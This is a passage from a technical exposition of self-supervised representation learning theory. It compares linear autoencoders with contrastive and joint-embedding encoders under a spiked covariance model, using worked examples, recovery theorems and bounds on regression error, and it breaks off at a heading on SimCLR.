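The vector $z$ holds the $r$ core features, where $r$ is much smaller than $d$. The matrix $U^\star$ has $r$ orthonormal columns, which spread the core features over the coordinates. The noise $\xi$ is uncorrelated across coordinates, but its variance may differ between them. The signal and noise are independent of each other, with mean zero and tails no heavier than a Gaussian's.

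The covariance of the input is therefore $\nu^2U^\star U^{\star\top}+\operatorname{diag}(\sigma_1^2,\dots,\sigma_d^2)$. The signal contributes to entries both on and off the diagonal, while the noise contributes only to the diagonal.

A small example makes this concrete. Take four coordinates and one core feature that affects them all equally, so that $U^\star$ is the single column $(1,1,1,1)/2$. Give the core feature a variance of 4 and the noise variances of 9, 1, 1 and 1. The covariance is

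$$\begin{pmatrix}1&1&1&1\\1&1&1&1\\1&1&1&1\\1&1&1&1\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}9&&&\\&1&&\\&&1&\\&&&1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}10&1&1&1\\1&2&1&1\\1&1&2&1\\1&1&1&2\end{pmatrix}.$$

Ji and colleagues study linear encoders, $f(x)=Wx$, where $W$ has $r$ rows. They measure recovery with the sine distance. If the columns of $U$ are perpendicular unit vectors that span the same directions as the rows of $W$, the squared sine distance is

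$$\|\sin\Theta(U,U^\star)\|_F^2=r-\|U^\top U^\star\|_F^2 .$$

With one core feature, the sine distance is the sine of the angle between the learned direction and the true one. With $r$ core features, it ranges from 0, when the two subspaces coincide, to $\sqrt r$, when they are perpendicular. Rotating the features among themselves doesn't change the distance, which is appropriate because a linear probe can undo a rotation by adjusting its weights.

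### Why a linear autoencoder can follow the noise

A linear autoencoder finds the same subspace as PCA because its best reconstruction is a projection onto $r$ dimensions. The squared error of a projection is the total variance of the data minus the variance inside the subspace. The total is fixed, so the error is smallest for the subspace with the most variance, which is the span of the top $r$ eigenvectors of the covariance. The error depends only on the amount of variance in the subspace, regardless of whether it is due to the signal or the noise.

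In the four-coordinate example, the total variance is 16. The signal direction has a variance of 7, of which 4 comes from the core feature and 3 from noise, so an autoencoder that kept only this direction would have an error of 9. Keeping only the noisy first coordinate would reduce the error to 6. The top eigenvector, roughly $(0.97, 0.15, 0.15, 0.15)$, reduces it further to 5.54. Its squared cosine with the signal is 0.5, so the two directions are 45 degrees apart. More data wouldn't help, because these values are already for an infinite sample.

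The failure depends on unequal noise. If all four noise variances were 3, the total noise would be the same, but every diagonal entry of the covariance would be 4. Adding the same amount to each diagonal entry does not change the eigenvectors, so the top eigenvector would match the signal exactly. Unequal noise also matters less when the signal is strong. With the original noise, raising the variance of the core feature from 4 to 16 increases the squared cosine from 0.5 to 0.93.

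Ji and colleagues extend the comparison to generative adversarial networks (GANs), which learn to produce samples that resemble the data. They cite a proof that a linear GAN trained with a particular distance between distributions also learns the PCA solution.

### How random masking removes the diagonal

For the contrastive encoder, Ji and colleagues use a simplified version of cropping. They randomly assign each coordinate of an input to one of two sets with equal probability. One view keeps the first set and replaces the second with zeros, and the other view does the reverse, so the two views share no coordinates.

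The loss is also simpler than InfoNCE. It is the average inner product between the features of negative pairs, minus the average for positive pairs, plus a penalty proportional to $\|WW^\top\|_F^2$. The penalty keeps the weights bounded and discourages duplicate features.

For a positive pair, the inner product is a weighted sum of products $x_ix_j$, with $x_i$ from one view and $x_j$ from the other. No coordinate appears in both views, so the squares $x_i^2$ never enter the sum, while all products of two different coordinates enter equally often on average. The positive pairs therefore contribute the covariance matrix with its diagonal, which contained all the noise, set to zero.

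The exact result is that, averaged over the random masks, the best encoder spans the top $r$ eigenvectors of

$$\Delta(XX^\top)-\frac{1}{n-1}X(\mathbf 1\mathbf 1^\top-I)X^\top .$$

Here $X$ has the $n$ inputs as its columns, $\Delta$ sets the diagonal of a matrix to zero, and $\mathbf 1$ is a vector of $n$ ones. The term after the minus sign comes from the negative pairs. With centred data, it adds $XX^\top/(n-1)$, which restores a small proportion of the diagonal, and that proportion shrinks towards zero as $n$ grows. In this linear model, masking removes the noise, and the negative pairs do little except correct for the mean.

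In the example, zeroing the diagonal leaves a matrix with ones everywhere else. The signal direction has an eigenvalue of 3 and every direction perpendicular to it has an eigenvalue of −1, so the top eigenvector is exactly the signal direction. This would hold even if the noise in the first coordinate had a variance of 900 instead of 9, although estimating the off-diagonal entries accurately would take more samples.

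The argument assumes that the noise is uncorrelated across coordinates, but in photographs it often isn't. Neighbouring pixels of sky, for example, tend to brighten and darken together. Suppose the first two coordinates in the example shared the same noise, with variance 9. The entry linking them would rise from 1 to 10, and masking would not remove the increase. The squared cosine would fall from 1 to 0.70.

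The link to PCA seems to extend beyond this simple contrastive loss. In *Understanding deep contrastive learning via coordinate wise optimization*, Tian derives PCA solutions for other contrastive losses in deep linear networks. He also finds that two-layer networks with ReLU units, which output zero for any negative input, can reach solutions of higher rank.

### The recovery theorems

Both of Ji and colleagues' recovery theorems concern the spiked covariance model with more samples than coordinates and far more coordinates than core features ($n>d\gg r$). They share three further assumptions:

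- The largest noise variance is at most a constant multiple of the smallest.
- The signal-to-noise ratio $\rho=\nu/\sigma_{(1)}$, where $\sigma_{(1)}^2$ is the largest noise variance, stays of constant order as $d$ grows.
- No coordinate carries too much of the signal. The incoherence constant $I(U^\star)$, which is the largest squared length of any row of $U^\star$, is at most of order $r\log d/d$.

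The squared row lengths average $r/d$, so the incoherence condition allows the largest to exceed the average by a factor of order $\log d$. A subspace drawn uniformly at random satisfies the condition on average.

The theorem on autoencoders adds requirements of its own. The noise variances must all differ, and the gap between the $r$-th and the $(r+1)$-th largest must be at least a fixed fraction of the largest:

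$$\frac{\sigma_{(1)}^2}{\sigma_{(r)}^2-\sigma_{(r+1)}^2}<C_\sigma .$$

Under these assumptions there are constants $C_\rho>0$ and $c$ between 0 and 1 such that, whenever $\rho<C_\rho$,

$$\mathbb E\,\|\sin\Theta(U^\star,U_{\mathrm{AE}})\|_F\ \ge\ c\sqrt r .$$

The sine distance is at most $\sqrt r$, so the autoencoder misses a fixed share of the signal however many samples it is trained on. The theorem gives no value for $C_\rho$, so we can't use it to tell how noisy a real dataset must be before this happens.

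The lower bound depends on the requirement on the gap, although Ji and colleagues describe the requirement as a technical one that guarantees the autoencoder's solution is unique. With equal noise variances, the covariance of the data would still have a unique set of top $r$ eigenvectors, but they would span the signal, so the lower bound would be false. The requirement also means that $r$ coordinates must have clearly larger noise variances than the rest, as in the four-coordinate example, where the variances drop from 9 to 1. If the variances instead fell smoothly from 9 to 1 over thousands of coordinates, the gap would shrink as $d$ grew and the theorem would not apply, though an autoencoder might still fail on such data.

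The contrastive theorem needs only the shared assumptions and the random masking. For any encoder that minimises the contrastive loss,

$$\mathbb E\,\|\sin\Theta(U^\star,U_{\mathrm{CL}})\|_F\ \lesssim\ \frac{r^{3/2}}{d}\log d+\sqrt{\frac{dr}{n}},$$

where $\lesssim$ hides a constant factor.

The term $\sqrt{dr/n}$ is the sampling error from estimating a $d\times d$ covariance matrix from $n$ unlabelled inputs, and it vanishes as $n$ grows. The term $r^{3/2}\log d/d$ is a bias that no amount of data removes. It arises because masking deletes the diagonal of the signal's covariance along with the noise, which rotates the eigenvectors when some coordinates carry more signal than others.

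The original example has no such bias, because the signal affects all four coordinates equally and masking removes the same amount from each diagonal entry. If the first coordinate carried twice as much signal as each of the others, the true direction would be $(2,1,1,1)/\sqrt7$, but the top eigenvector after masking would be proportional to $(1.30,1,1,1)$, at a sine distance of 0.21 from the truth even with infinite data. If the signal were entirely in the first coordinate, the two views would share no signal and the contrastive encoder would learn nothing. The autoencoder would still succeed, since that coordinate would have a variance of 13, against 1 for each of the others. The incoherence condition rules out such cases.

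The bias becomes small when there are many coordinates. For 10 core features, 10,000 coordinates and 10 million inputs, the bias term is about 0.03 and the sampling term about 0.1, ignoring the hidden constant. The largest possible sine distance in this case is 3.2.

Ji and colleagues checked the theorems by simulation. They drew data from the spiked covariance model and minimised the contrastive loss by gradient descent for up to 50,000 steps, with a new random mask at every step. They then measured the learned encoder's error by its sine distance. In one set of runs they increased the number of coordinates with the sample size fixed at 20,000, and in another they increased the sample size with the number of coordinates fixed at 40. The contrastive encoder's error fell in both sets, while the autoencoder's barely changed.

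The fall with more coordinates cannot continue indefinitely at a fixed sample size, because the sampling term grows with $d$. The simulations are good evidence that the theorems describe samples of realistic size, but they don't test how closely the model resembles photographs, because the simulated data satisfy the model by construction.

Some evidence suggests that variance is a poor guide to what matters in real images. *Learning by Reconstruction Produces Uninformative Features For Perception* (2024) reports that a classifier reached 45% accuracy on images reduced to their high-variance directions and 55% on images reduced to low-variance ones. An encoder that kept the directions with the most variance would have discarded the more useful ones. This supports the account of why autoencoders fail, though the result concerns image classes and may not be due to the model's independent noise.

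### Masked inputs for an autoencoder

Because only the contrastive encoder uses augmentation in the original comparison, Ji and colleagues also analysed an autoencoder that receives the same masked views and must reconstruct each view from itself. The lower bound still holds, and the best encoder now spans the top eigenvectors of $2D(XX^\top)+\Delta(XX^\top)$, where $D$ keeps only the diagonal of a matrix.

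Masking doubles the weight of the diagonal relative to the off-diagonal entries, because a visible coordinate always appears with itself, while any other coordinate appears in the same view only half the time. In the four-coordinate example, masking lowers the squared cosine from 0.5 to 0.36.

This autoencoder differs from the masked autoencoders trained on photographs, which predict hidden patches from visible ones. If the noise in a hidden coordinate is independent of the visible coordinates, it is unpredictable, so learning it does not improve the reconstruction. Zhang, Wang and Wang argue in *How Mask Matters* (2022) that masked autoencoders are closely related to contrastive learning, because reconstruction implicitly aligns the features of different masked versions of an image.

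*Joint-Embedding vs Reconstruction* (Van Assel, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) solves the linear version of this harder task, in which the network must rebuild the original input from an altered one. Applying its formula to the four-coordinate example with half the coordinates masked gives an encoder proportional to $(1.92,1,1,1)$. The encoder's squared cosine with the signal is 0.91, compared with 0.5 for the plain autoencoder. But if the noise variance in the first coordinate rises from 9 to 100, the squared cosine falls to 0.56, while the contrastive encoder with disjoint views still recovers the signal exactly.

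### Matching the augmentation to the noise

Van Assel and colleagues then asked what an augmentation must do for each kind of training to recover the signal. Their reconstruction model minimises the squared difference between an input and the decoder's output for an augmented copy of it. Their joint-embedding model minimises the squared distance between the features of two augmented copies of the same input, and it prevents collapse by requiring the features to have unit variance and be uncorrelated.

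Both problems have closed-form solutions when the networks are linear. Write $C$ for the covariance of the data and $\Sigma_\tau$ for the extra covariance that the augmentation adds. For augmentations that leave an input unchanged on average, the leading direction $w$ in each solution maximises

$$\frac{w^\top C^2w}{w^\top(C+\Sigma_\tau)w}\ \ \text{(reconstruction)},\qquad \frac{w^\top Cw}{w^\top(C+\Sigma_\tau)w}\ \ \text{(joint embedding)},$$

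and further directions follow in order of the same ratio. Consider a direction in which the data have variance $v$ and the augmentation adds variance $a$, and suppose that data and augmentation share the same axes. Reconstruction ranks the direction by $v^2/(v+a)$, which rises with the size of $v$. Joint embedding ranks it by $v/(v+a)$, the share of the variance that two views have in common. A direction with enormous variance ranks low under joint embedding if the augmentation disturbs it enough.

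To compare the methods, Van Assel and colleagues split the data into $k$ directions that carry only signal and $d-k$ that carry only noise. This differs from the model of Ji and colleagues, where noise affects every coordinate, including those that carry signal. The augmentation adds generic jitter and a second random term with the same distribution as the noise in the data, multiplied by a factor $\alpha$. A larger $\alpha$ aligns the augmentation better with the noise.

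Let $s_i$ be the signal variance in direction $i$, $\theta_i$ the variance of the jitter there and $g_i$ the noise variance. With unlimited data, an encoder recovers the signal if and only if $\alpha^2$ exceeds a threshold:

$$\alpha_{\mathrm{RC}}^2=\max_{i>k}\left(\frac{g_i}{\eta^2}-\frac{\theta_i}{g_i}-1\right),\qquad \alpha_{\mathrm{JE}}^2=\max_{i>k}\left(\frac{1-\delta}{\delta}-\frac{\theta_i}{g_i}\right).$$

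The subscripts stand for reconstruction and joint embedding. The lowest scores of any signal direction under the two rankings are $\eta^2=\min_{i\le k} s_i^2/(s_i+\theta_i)$ and $\delta=\min_{i\le k} s_i/(s_i+\theta_i)$. The thresholds require every noise direction to rank below every signal direction.

Suppose the signal has a variance of 4 in one direction, and the jitter adds a variance of 1 in that direction only. Then $\eta^2$ is 3.2 and $\delta$ is 0.8. If the noise has a variance of 16, reconstruction needs $\alpha$ above 2, but joint embedding only needs it above 0.5. If the noise has a variance of 1, reconstruction needs no alignment because the signal already dominates. Joint embedding still needs $\alpha$ above 0.5, because its threshold in this example doesn't depend on the noise variance.

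More generally, reconstruction has the lower threshold when every noise variance is below $\eta^2/\delta$, and joint embedding has the lower threshold when every noise variance is above it. In the example, $\eta^2/\delta$ is 4, which equals the signal variance. The result doesn't determine which threshold is lower when some noise variances are below $\eta^2/\delta$ and others are above it.

Reconstruction is the better choice when the signal accounts for most of the variance and nobody knows which augmentations would imitate the noise. Van Assel and colleagues expect strong irrelevant variation, such as image backgrounds or laboratory batch effects in gene-expression data, to be more common in practice, and they recommend joint embedding for such data.

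#### Why more unlabelled data doesn't help

Both thresholds apply to an infinite sample. If a noise direction ranks above a signal direction in the population, more data only make the encoder more likely to learn the noise direction. An unlabelled dataset does not identify which sources of variance are signal and which are noise, so in these models that information comes only from the augmentation.

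For supervised regression, by contrast, Van Assel and colleagues prove that a linear model trained on noisy inputs converges, as the sample grows, to the model it would have learned from clean inputs, whatever the augmentation. The noise is unrelated to the labels, so any chance correlation between them averages out. With perfect alignment, where $\alpha$ tends to infinity, all three kinds of training succeed at any sample size.

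This adds a condition to the theorem of Ji and colleagues, in which more unlabelled data reduces the error. Their setting already has alignment because random masks suit noise that is independent across coordinates. The same condition would explain SimCLR's gain from colour distortion, since colour does little to distinguish most object classes.

#### Experiments with added corruption

Van Assel and colleagues tested the thresholds with linear models on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, to which they added Gaussian noise of known strength. They measured the difference between a linear probe's loss on the noisy data and its loss on the clean data. Reconstruction worked under weak noise with any augmentation, but it needed strong alignment when the noise variance was a thousand times larger. Joint embedding needed some alignment at both noise levels and was much less sensitive to the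 increase. The supervised model reached the best possible loss with either more data or more alignment. The same pattern held on two other image datasets and a collection of single-cell gene-expression data.

They also compared three deep encoders on ImageNet-100, a subset of ImageNet, under corruptions at five levels of severity. BYOL, from *Bootstrap your own latent*, and DINO, a forerunner of DINOv3, are joint-embedding methods. The third encoder, MAE, is a masked autoencoder. The table gives linear-probe accuracy at the mildest and most severe levels.

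| Encoder | Pixelation (%) | Gaussian noise (%) | Zoom blur (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BYOL | 66.7 → 58.7 | 67.2 → 56.4 | 70.1 → 63.8 |
| DINO | 68.7 → 60.2 | 67.6 → 59.0 | 69.4 → 64.9 |
| MAE | 64.9 → 46.8 | 61.6 → 44.8 | 64.1 → 51.3 |

On average, MAE lost 25.1% of its accuracy between the two levels, compared with 12.4% for BYOL and 10.5% for DINO. The direction of this difference agrees with the theory. BYOL used a ResNet while the other two used vision transformers, but the gap between DINO and MAE was just as large even though they had the same type of architecture.

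Masked autoencoders gain a lot from fine-tuning, so MAE may have kept some of the signal under heavy corruption in a form that a linear probe could not use. Because the experiment measures classification accuracy, it can't distinguish this from a failure to recover the signal.

An experiment on CIFAR-10 tested alignment more directly. Heavy fog in the data blurred the separation between classes in the features of VICReg, a joint-embedding method. Adding lighter fog as an augmentation restored some of the separation, so even partial imitation of the noise seems to help. However, the evidence is a two-dimensional plot of the features, which is less reliable than a probe score.

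### Nonlinear encoders and sparse signals

The proofs so far cover only linear encoders, for which recovering the features means choosing eigenvectors. In *Toward Understanding the Feature Learning Process of Self-supervised Contrastive Learning*, Wen and Li (2021) analysed a ReLU network with one hidden layer, trained by stochastic gradient descent. Their data follow a sparse coding model, in which each input combines a few active features from a large dictionary with noise that spreads over all directions and can be far larger than the signal.

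Wen and Li proved that contrastive learning finds the sparse features if the augmentation is suitable. Their explanation, feature decoupling, resembles the removal of the diagonal. Random masking makes the dense noise nearly uncorrelated between the two views but leaves the sparse features correlated, so the network can match the views only by using the sparse features. Unlike the theorems for linear encoders, which describe only the best solution, this result follows the training process.

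Joint-embedding methods without negatives may not share this guarantee. *Contrasting the landscape of contrastive and non-contrastive learning* (2022) also studies sparse coding with random masking and single-layer ReLU encoders, but without noise. In this setting, the contrastive loss reaches its minimum only when the encoder matches the true dictionary. The non-contrastive loss has infinitely many other global minima where the encoder hasn't collapsed but has learned the wrong features. Avoiding collapse is therefore not enough for recovery, even without noise. This is a weakness of the loss, but a training algorithm might still avoid the bad minima, so the result doesn't prove that such methods fail in practice.

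Nonlinearity also weakens the case against autoencoders. *A Solvable High-Dimensional Model Where Nonlinear Autoencoders Learn Structure Invisible to PCA* describes data with two latent factors that are dependent but uncorrelated. One appears in the covariance and the other only in higher-order statistics. A nonlinear autoencoder can find the second factor, but a linear one misses it. The linear contrastive encoder of Ji and colleagues would miss it too, because it uses only covariances. In the same model, the nonlinear autoencoder's reconstruction error on test data is a poor guide to how well it has learned this structure.

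## How an error in the features becomes an error in the regression

Sine distance measures how far the learned directions lie from the true ones. Anyone who uses a linear probe cares about squared error instead, and the squared error that a given distance causes depends on the target and the noise. Ji and colleagues study a target that is linear in the core features:

$$y=\frac{\langle z,w^\star\rangle}{\nu}+\varepsilon .$$

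As before, $z$ holds the core features, each with variance $\nu^2$. The unit vector $w^\star$ sets how much each feature contributes to the target, and $\varepsilon$ is label noise with mean zero, independent of the input. Dividing by $\nu$ gives the predictable part of the target a variance of 1, so an error of 0.25 on that part means the probe leaves a quarter of that variance unexplained.

Even an encoder that recovers the core directions exactly leaves some of this variance unexplained. It projects a noisy input, so its features equal the core features plus the noise in those directions. Excess risk measures how much worse an encoder does than this reference encoder, not how far it is from perfect prediction.

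### Two theorems with unlimited labels

Under the assumptions of the contrastive recovery theorem, the expected excess risk of the contrastive encoder satisfies

$$\mathbb E\,[\mathcal E(W_{\mathrm{CL}})]\ \lesssim\ \frac{r^{3/2}}{d}\log d+\sqrt{\frac{dr}{n}} .$$

The right-hand side also bounds its sine distance. Ji and colleagues prove that the autoencoder's expected excess risk stays above a positive constant that does not depend on $n$ or $d$. For this result, they add to the assumptions of the autoencoder's recovery theorem that the number of core features stays below a fixed limit and that the signal-to-noise ratio $\rho$ is small enough. Similar results hold for binary classification, with the error rate in place of squared error.

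The upper bound comes from an inequality that holds for any $r$ orthonormal directions. The excess risk is at most a constant times $(1+\rho^{-2})$ times the sine of the largest angle between the learned and the true subspace. So in this model, good recovery guarantees a regression error close to the reference, whatever the training method.

The lower bound is weaker than it looks. Its proof rests on the inequality

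$$\mathcal E\ \ge\ \frac{\rho^2}{1+\rho^2}-\kappa\rho^2\sum_{i=1}^r\cos^2\theta_i ,$$

where the $\theta_i$ are the angles between the two subspaces and $\kappa$ is the ratio of the largest noise variance to the smallest. The right-hand side is positive only if the squared cosines add up to less than $1/(\kappa(1+\rho^2))$, so the encoder must have missed nearly all of the signal. In the four-coordinate example, where the core feature has variance 4 and the noise variances are 9, 1, 1 and 1, that threshold is 1/13. The autoencoder's squared cosine is 0.5, so the inequality gives no information about it. The guaranteed constant can also be small, since it is at most $\rho^2/(1+\rho^2)$, or 0.2 when $\rho$ is one half.

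Both theorems assume the best possible probe weights for each encoder, so neither includes the error from estimating those weights with a limited number of labels. The accompanying simulations don't show the effect of scarce labels either, because Ji and colleagues fitted each probe on as many labelled examples as the encoder had unlabelled ones (20,000 in the runs that varied the number of coordinates). The excess risks in the simulations followed the same pattern as the sine distances.

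### What a misaligned direction costs

The appendix of the same paper contains an exact formula for the error of the best probe on any $r$ orthonormal directions. If the columns of $U$ are those directions and $\Sigma$ is the diagonal noise covariance, the unexplained share of the target's predictable part is

$$w^{\star\top}\Big(I-\nu^2\,U^{\star\top}U\big(\nu^2U^\top U^\star U^{\star\top}U+U^\top\Sigma U\big)^{-1}U^\top U^\star\Big)w^\star .$$

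Ji and colleagues use it as a step in their proofs. It is more informative than the theorems because it gives the size of the error instead of its rate. The calculations in the rest of this discussion of the spiked covariance model follow from it but do not appear in the paper.

We first assume that every coordinate has noise variance $\sigma^2$. We can rotate the learned and core features so that each learned direction makes an angle $\theta_i$ with one core direction and is perpendicular to the others. The regression then splits into $r$ separate problems, and in each the learned feature equals $\cos\theta_i$ times a core feature, plus noise of variance $\sigma^2$.

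The probe can correct the shrinkage by dividing by $\cos\theta_i$. Doing so restores the signal but multiplies the noise variance by $1/\cos^2\theta_i$. A misaligned encoder therefore behaves like a perfectly aligned one that receives noisier data. The unexplained share rises from $\sigma^2/(\nu^2+\sigma^2)$ to $\sigma^2/(\nu^2\cos^2\theta_i+\sigma^2)$. Let $b_i$ be the component of $w^\star$ along the $i$-th core direction. Taking the difference and adding up over the directions gives the exact excess risk:

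$$\mathcal E=\sum_{i=1}^{r} b_i^2\,\frac{\nu^2\sigma^2\sin^2\theta_i}{(\nu^2+\sigma^2)(\nu^2\cos^2\theta_i+\sigma^2)} .$$

The table evaluates this formula for one core feature with variance 1, at two levels of noise.

| Squared cosine of the angle | Excess risk, noise variance 1 | Excess risk, noise variance 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.026 | 0.001 |
| 0.5 | 0.167 | 0.010 |
| 0.1 | 0.409 | 0.081 |
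| 0 | 0.500 | 0.990 |

When noise is low, an encoder that is 45 degrees off loses only 1% of the target's variance. At a squared cosine of 0.1, the loss is still only 8%, because the probe can amplify a faint copy of the signal without amplifying much noise. The loss becomes severe only when the encoder has dropped the direction almost completely. When the noise is as strong as the signal, an encoder that is 45 degrees off loses 17% of the target's variance, which is a third of what the reference probe could explain.

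For small angles, the excess risk grows with the square of the sine. When the sine is 0.1 and the signal and noise variances are equal, the excess risk is 0.0025. The theorem for the contrastive encoder bounds the risk by a multiple of the sine itself, so when the noise is equal across coordinates, the bound greatly overestimates the effect of small errors.

The factor $b_i^2$ matters as much as the angle, because poor recovery of a direction increases the excess risk only if the target uses that direction. Suppose there are two core features, again with signal and noise variances of 1, and an encoder recovers the first exactly and loses the second completely. Its sine distance is 1, out of a maximum of 1.41. The excess risk is zero for a target that depends only on the first feature, 0.5 for one that depends only on the second, and 0.25 for one that uses both equally.

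### Why exact recovery need not give the lowest error

When the noise variance differs between coordinates, the core directions are no longer the best ones to keep. The best linear predictor of the target from the whole input has weights $\Sigma^{-1}U^\star a$, where the vector $a$ depends on $w^\star$. An encoder with $r$ features that lets a probe match this predictor for every $w^\star$ must therefore span the columns of $\Sigma^{-1}U^\star$. The factor $\Sigma^{-1}$ divides each coordinate's signal by its noise variance, so noisier coordinates get less weight. If all the noise variances are equal, the best subspace is the core subspace.

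The four-coordinate example shows how much this can matter. Each row of the table describes an encoder that keeps a single direction.

| Direction kept | Squared cosine with the core direction | Unexplained share of the target |
|---|---|---|
| Linear autoencoder, (0.97, 0.15, 0.15, 0.15) | 0.50 | 0.81 |
| Exact core direction, (1, 1, 1, 1)/2 | 1.00 | 0.43 |
| Tilted away from the noisy coordinate, (−0.26, 0.56, 0.56, 0.56) | 0.50 | 0.43 |
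| Best linear predictor, proportional to (1/9, 1, 1, 1) | 0.80 | 0.24 |

The contrastive encoder with random masking recovers the core direction exactly and leaves 43% of the target's variance unexplained, compared with 81% for the autoencoder, so the ranking in the theorems holds here. But a direction 26 degrees away from the core leaves only 24% unexplained. Its excess risk relative to the core direction is −0.19, since excess risk can be negative when the reference encoder is suboptimal.

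The autoencoder and the tilted direction are both exactly 45 degrees from the core, so they have the same sine distance. But one leaves almost twice as much variance unexplained as the other because it leans towards the noisy coordinate instead of away from it, a difference that sine distance doesn't measure.

The exact encoder's loss comes from discarding the direction (−3, 1, 1, 1). This direction is perpendicular to the core and contains no signal, but its noise is correlated with the noise in the core feature because the noisy first coordinate enters both. A predictor with access to both could subtract part of the noise and reduce the noise variance in the core feature from 3 to 1.29. The exact encoder keeps only the core direction, so a predictor using its output cannot make this correction. If all coordinates had equal noise, the noise in the two directions would be uncorrelated, and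 the discarded direction would not improve the prediction.

Unequal noise also changes how the risk responds to small errors. Tilting the core direction by about 6 degrees towards the noisy coordinate raises the unexplained share by 0.056, and tilting it equally far the other way lowers the share by the same amount. The change is proportional to the angle, not to its square, so a bound that is linear in the sine, like the one Ji and colleagues prove, is the right kind for the general case.

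#### One more feature

The theorems compare encoders with exactly as many features as there are core features, and adding just one more feature can change the comparison. Nobody knows how many core features real data has, and practical encoders have hundreds or thousands of features.

If the autoencoder in the example keeps two directions, it adds its second eigenvector, which is the tilted direction in the table. The two span a plane that contains both the core direction and the best linear predictor, so a probe on these two features leaves 24% unexplained, the lowest error any linear predictor can reach. Although the autoencoder looked worst with one feature, its error with two is lower than that of the contrastive encoder, which recovered the core direction perfectly.

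The lower bound on the autoencoder's risk depends on a tight limit on the number of features. An encoder with spare capacity can encode the noise without losing the signal. This does not solve the problem in general, because with many noisy coordinates an autoencoder would need room for most of them before it captured the signal.

#### Diverging measures in simulation

Simulations by Ji and colleagues also show that excess risk can vary widely while feature recovery barely changes. In their transfer experiments, encoders were trained partly on labels from other tasks, and a probe then predicted a new target. With ten core features, the largest possible sine distance was 3.16. Across 22 settings, the sine distance stayed between 1.97 and 2.08, a range of about 6%, while the excess risk varied more than tenfold, from 0.0055 to 0.0587.

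A sine distance of 2 corresponds to an average squared sine of 0.4. The equal-noise formula shows how such seemingly serious misalignment could coexist with such small risks. If all ten angles were the same, the excess risk would be 0.125 with noise as strong as the signal but only 0.0065 with noise at 1% of the signal's variance. Differences between the new target and the directions the encoder lost could account for some of the variation. Whatever the cause, ranking these encoders by sine distance would have been a poor way to predict their regression errors.

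### The cost of few labels

A probe estimates its weights from $m$ labelled examples, and the estimation error grows with the number of features $p$. For ordinary least squares, this error is roughly the variance of the label noise times $p/m$. In the example, adding the autoencoder's second feature would therefore double the estimation error while cutting the unexplained share by more than two thirds. With very few labels, adding it could increase the total error.

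Lin and Mei (2025), in *A Statistical Theory of Contrastive Learning via Approximate Sufficient Statistics*, bound both parts of the error together. They do not assume a spiked covariance model or measure the distance to a true subspace. Their measure of an encoder is the information about one view that is lost when the other view is replaced by its features:

$$\operatorname{Suff}(f)=I(v_1;v_2)-I(f(v_1);v_2).$$

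Here $v_1$ and $v_2$ are two views of the same input and $I$ is mutual information. Lin and Mei call this quantity the sufficiency of the encoder, after the sufficient statistics of classical theory, although smaller values are better. It is zero when the features retain all the information in one view that helps predict the other. Lin and Mei also define versions based on other measures of information.

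Contrastive training lowers this quantity. The InfoNCE loss approaches its minimum when the encoder's similarity scores match the statistical dependence between views, and an encoder that discards information about the other view can't reach that minimum. With a large batch, an encoder's sufficiency is therefore at most about the gap between its loss and the lowest possible loss. Lin and Mei's bound on the sampling error depends on the total number of pairs, not on the batch size.

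#### Regression with any predictor

Write $h^\star(x)$ for the best prediction of the target from the original input. Lin and Mei prove that some function $h$ of the features satisfies

$$\mathbb E\big[(h(f(v))-h^\star(x))^2\big]\ \le\ c\Big(B^2\sqrt{\operatorname{Suff}(f)}+\epsilon_{\mathrm{aug}}\Big),\qquad \epsilon_{\mathrm{aug}}=\mathbb E\big[(h^\star(v)-h^\star(x))^2\big],$$

where $v$ is a view of $x$, $B$ limits the size of the target's expected value given a view, and $c$ is a constant. Because of the square root, an encoder must lose a hundred times less information to make the first term ten times smaller.

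The term $\epsilon_{\mathrm{aug}}$ is the error that the augmentation introduces by changing the target. Lin and Mei give the example of predicting a person's age from a photograph of their face. Rotating or rescaling the photograph doesn't change the age, so the term should be small. But if the target is a dog's horizontal position, measured from the centre of the frame, an augmentation that mirrors half of the photographs reverses the target's sign half the time. In that case $\epsilon_{\mathrm{aug}}$ is twice the variance of the target, which is worse than the error from always guessing the average position. The encoders that Ericsson and Gouk trained with only crops and flips did poorly on the positions of facial landmarks, as one would expect from this term, though a large upper bound does not prove that an encoder must fail.

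#### Regression with a linear probe

The function $h$ in that result can be any function at all, so the result doesn't yet apply to linear probes. For them, Lin and Mei analyse a target that is linear in the raw input and a linear encoder with $p$ features. They fit the probe by least squares on $m$ labelled views and clip its predictions to the known range of the target. If the label noise has variance $\sigma_y^2$ and $B$ now limits the size of the noise-free target, the expected squared error is at most

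$$\sigma_y^2+c\Big(B^2\sqrt{\operatorname{Suff}(f)}+\epsilon_{\mathrm{aug}}+(\sigma_y^2+B^2)\,\frac{p\log m}{m}\Big).$$

Least squares on a raw input with $d$ coordinates and $m$ labels has an excess error of order $d/m$. With 10,000 coordinates and 20,000 labels, $d/m$ is 0.5. An encoder that reduces the input to ten features lowers this term to about 0.0005, ignoring constants. Needing fewer labels for the same error is the main statistical benefit of a small representation, and the theorems that assume unlimited labels leave it out.

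The other two terms do not shrink as the number of labels grows. If they add up to 0.05, least squares on the raw input would catch up at around 200,000 labels and do better beyond that, because it has no approximation error in this setting. An imperfect encoder is therefore most useful when labels are scarce. This comparison is between upper bounds, so a crossing point is plausible, but its exact location means little.

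To reduce the number of labels the regression needs, an encoder must lose little information and also have few features. An encoder that copies the input loses no information, so Lin and Mei's sufficiency measure is zero, but it has $p=d$ features and the regression needs just as many labels as before. Lin and Mei acknowledge that their measure does not account for redundancy in the features.

#### When a good predictor exists but is not linear

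A linear encoder keeps one part of each view and discards the rest. The bound for linear probes also requires the discarded part to have an average of zero for every value of the kept part. Views with a standard normal distribution meet this condition, but many others don't.

In the earlier example, a linear probe could not recover the square of the dog's position from the position itself. Suppose now that the input contains both the position and its square, that positions are spread symmetrically about the centre, and that the target is the square. A linear predictor on the raw input would be perfect. An encoder that keeps only the position loses no information, because the square can be computed from it, but a linear probe on the encoder's output does no better than predicting the average.

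So a linear probe can fail even when the encoder is sufficient and the target is linear in the input. Any theory of linear evaluation has to explain why a linear function of the features can predict the target, as well as why the features contain the information needed to predict it.

#### A worked case for SimCLR

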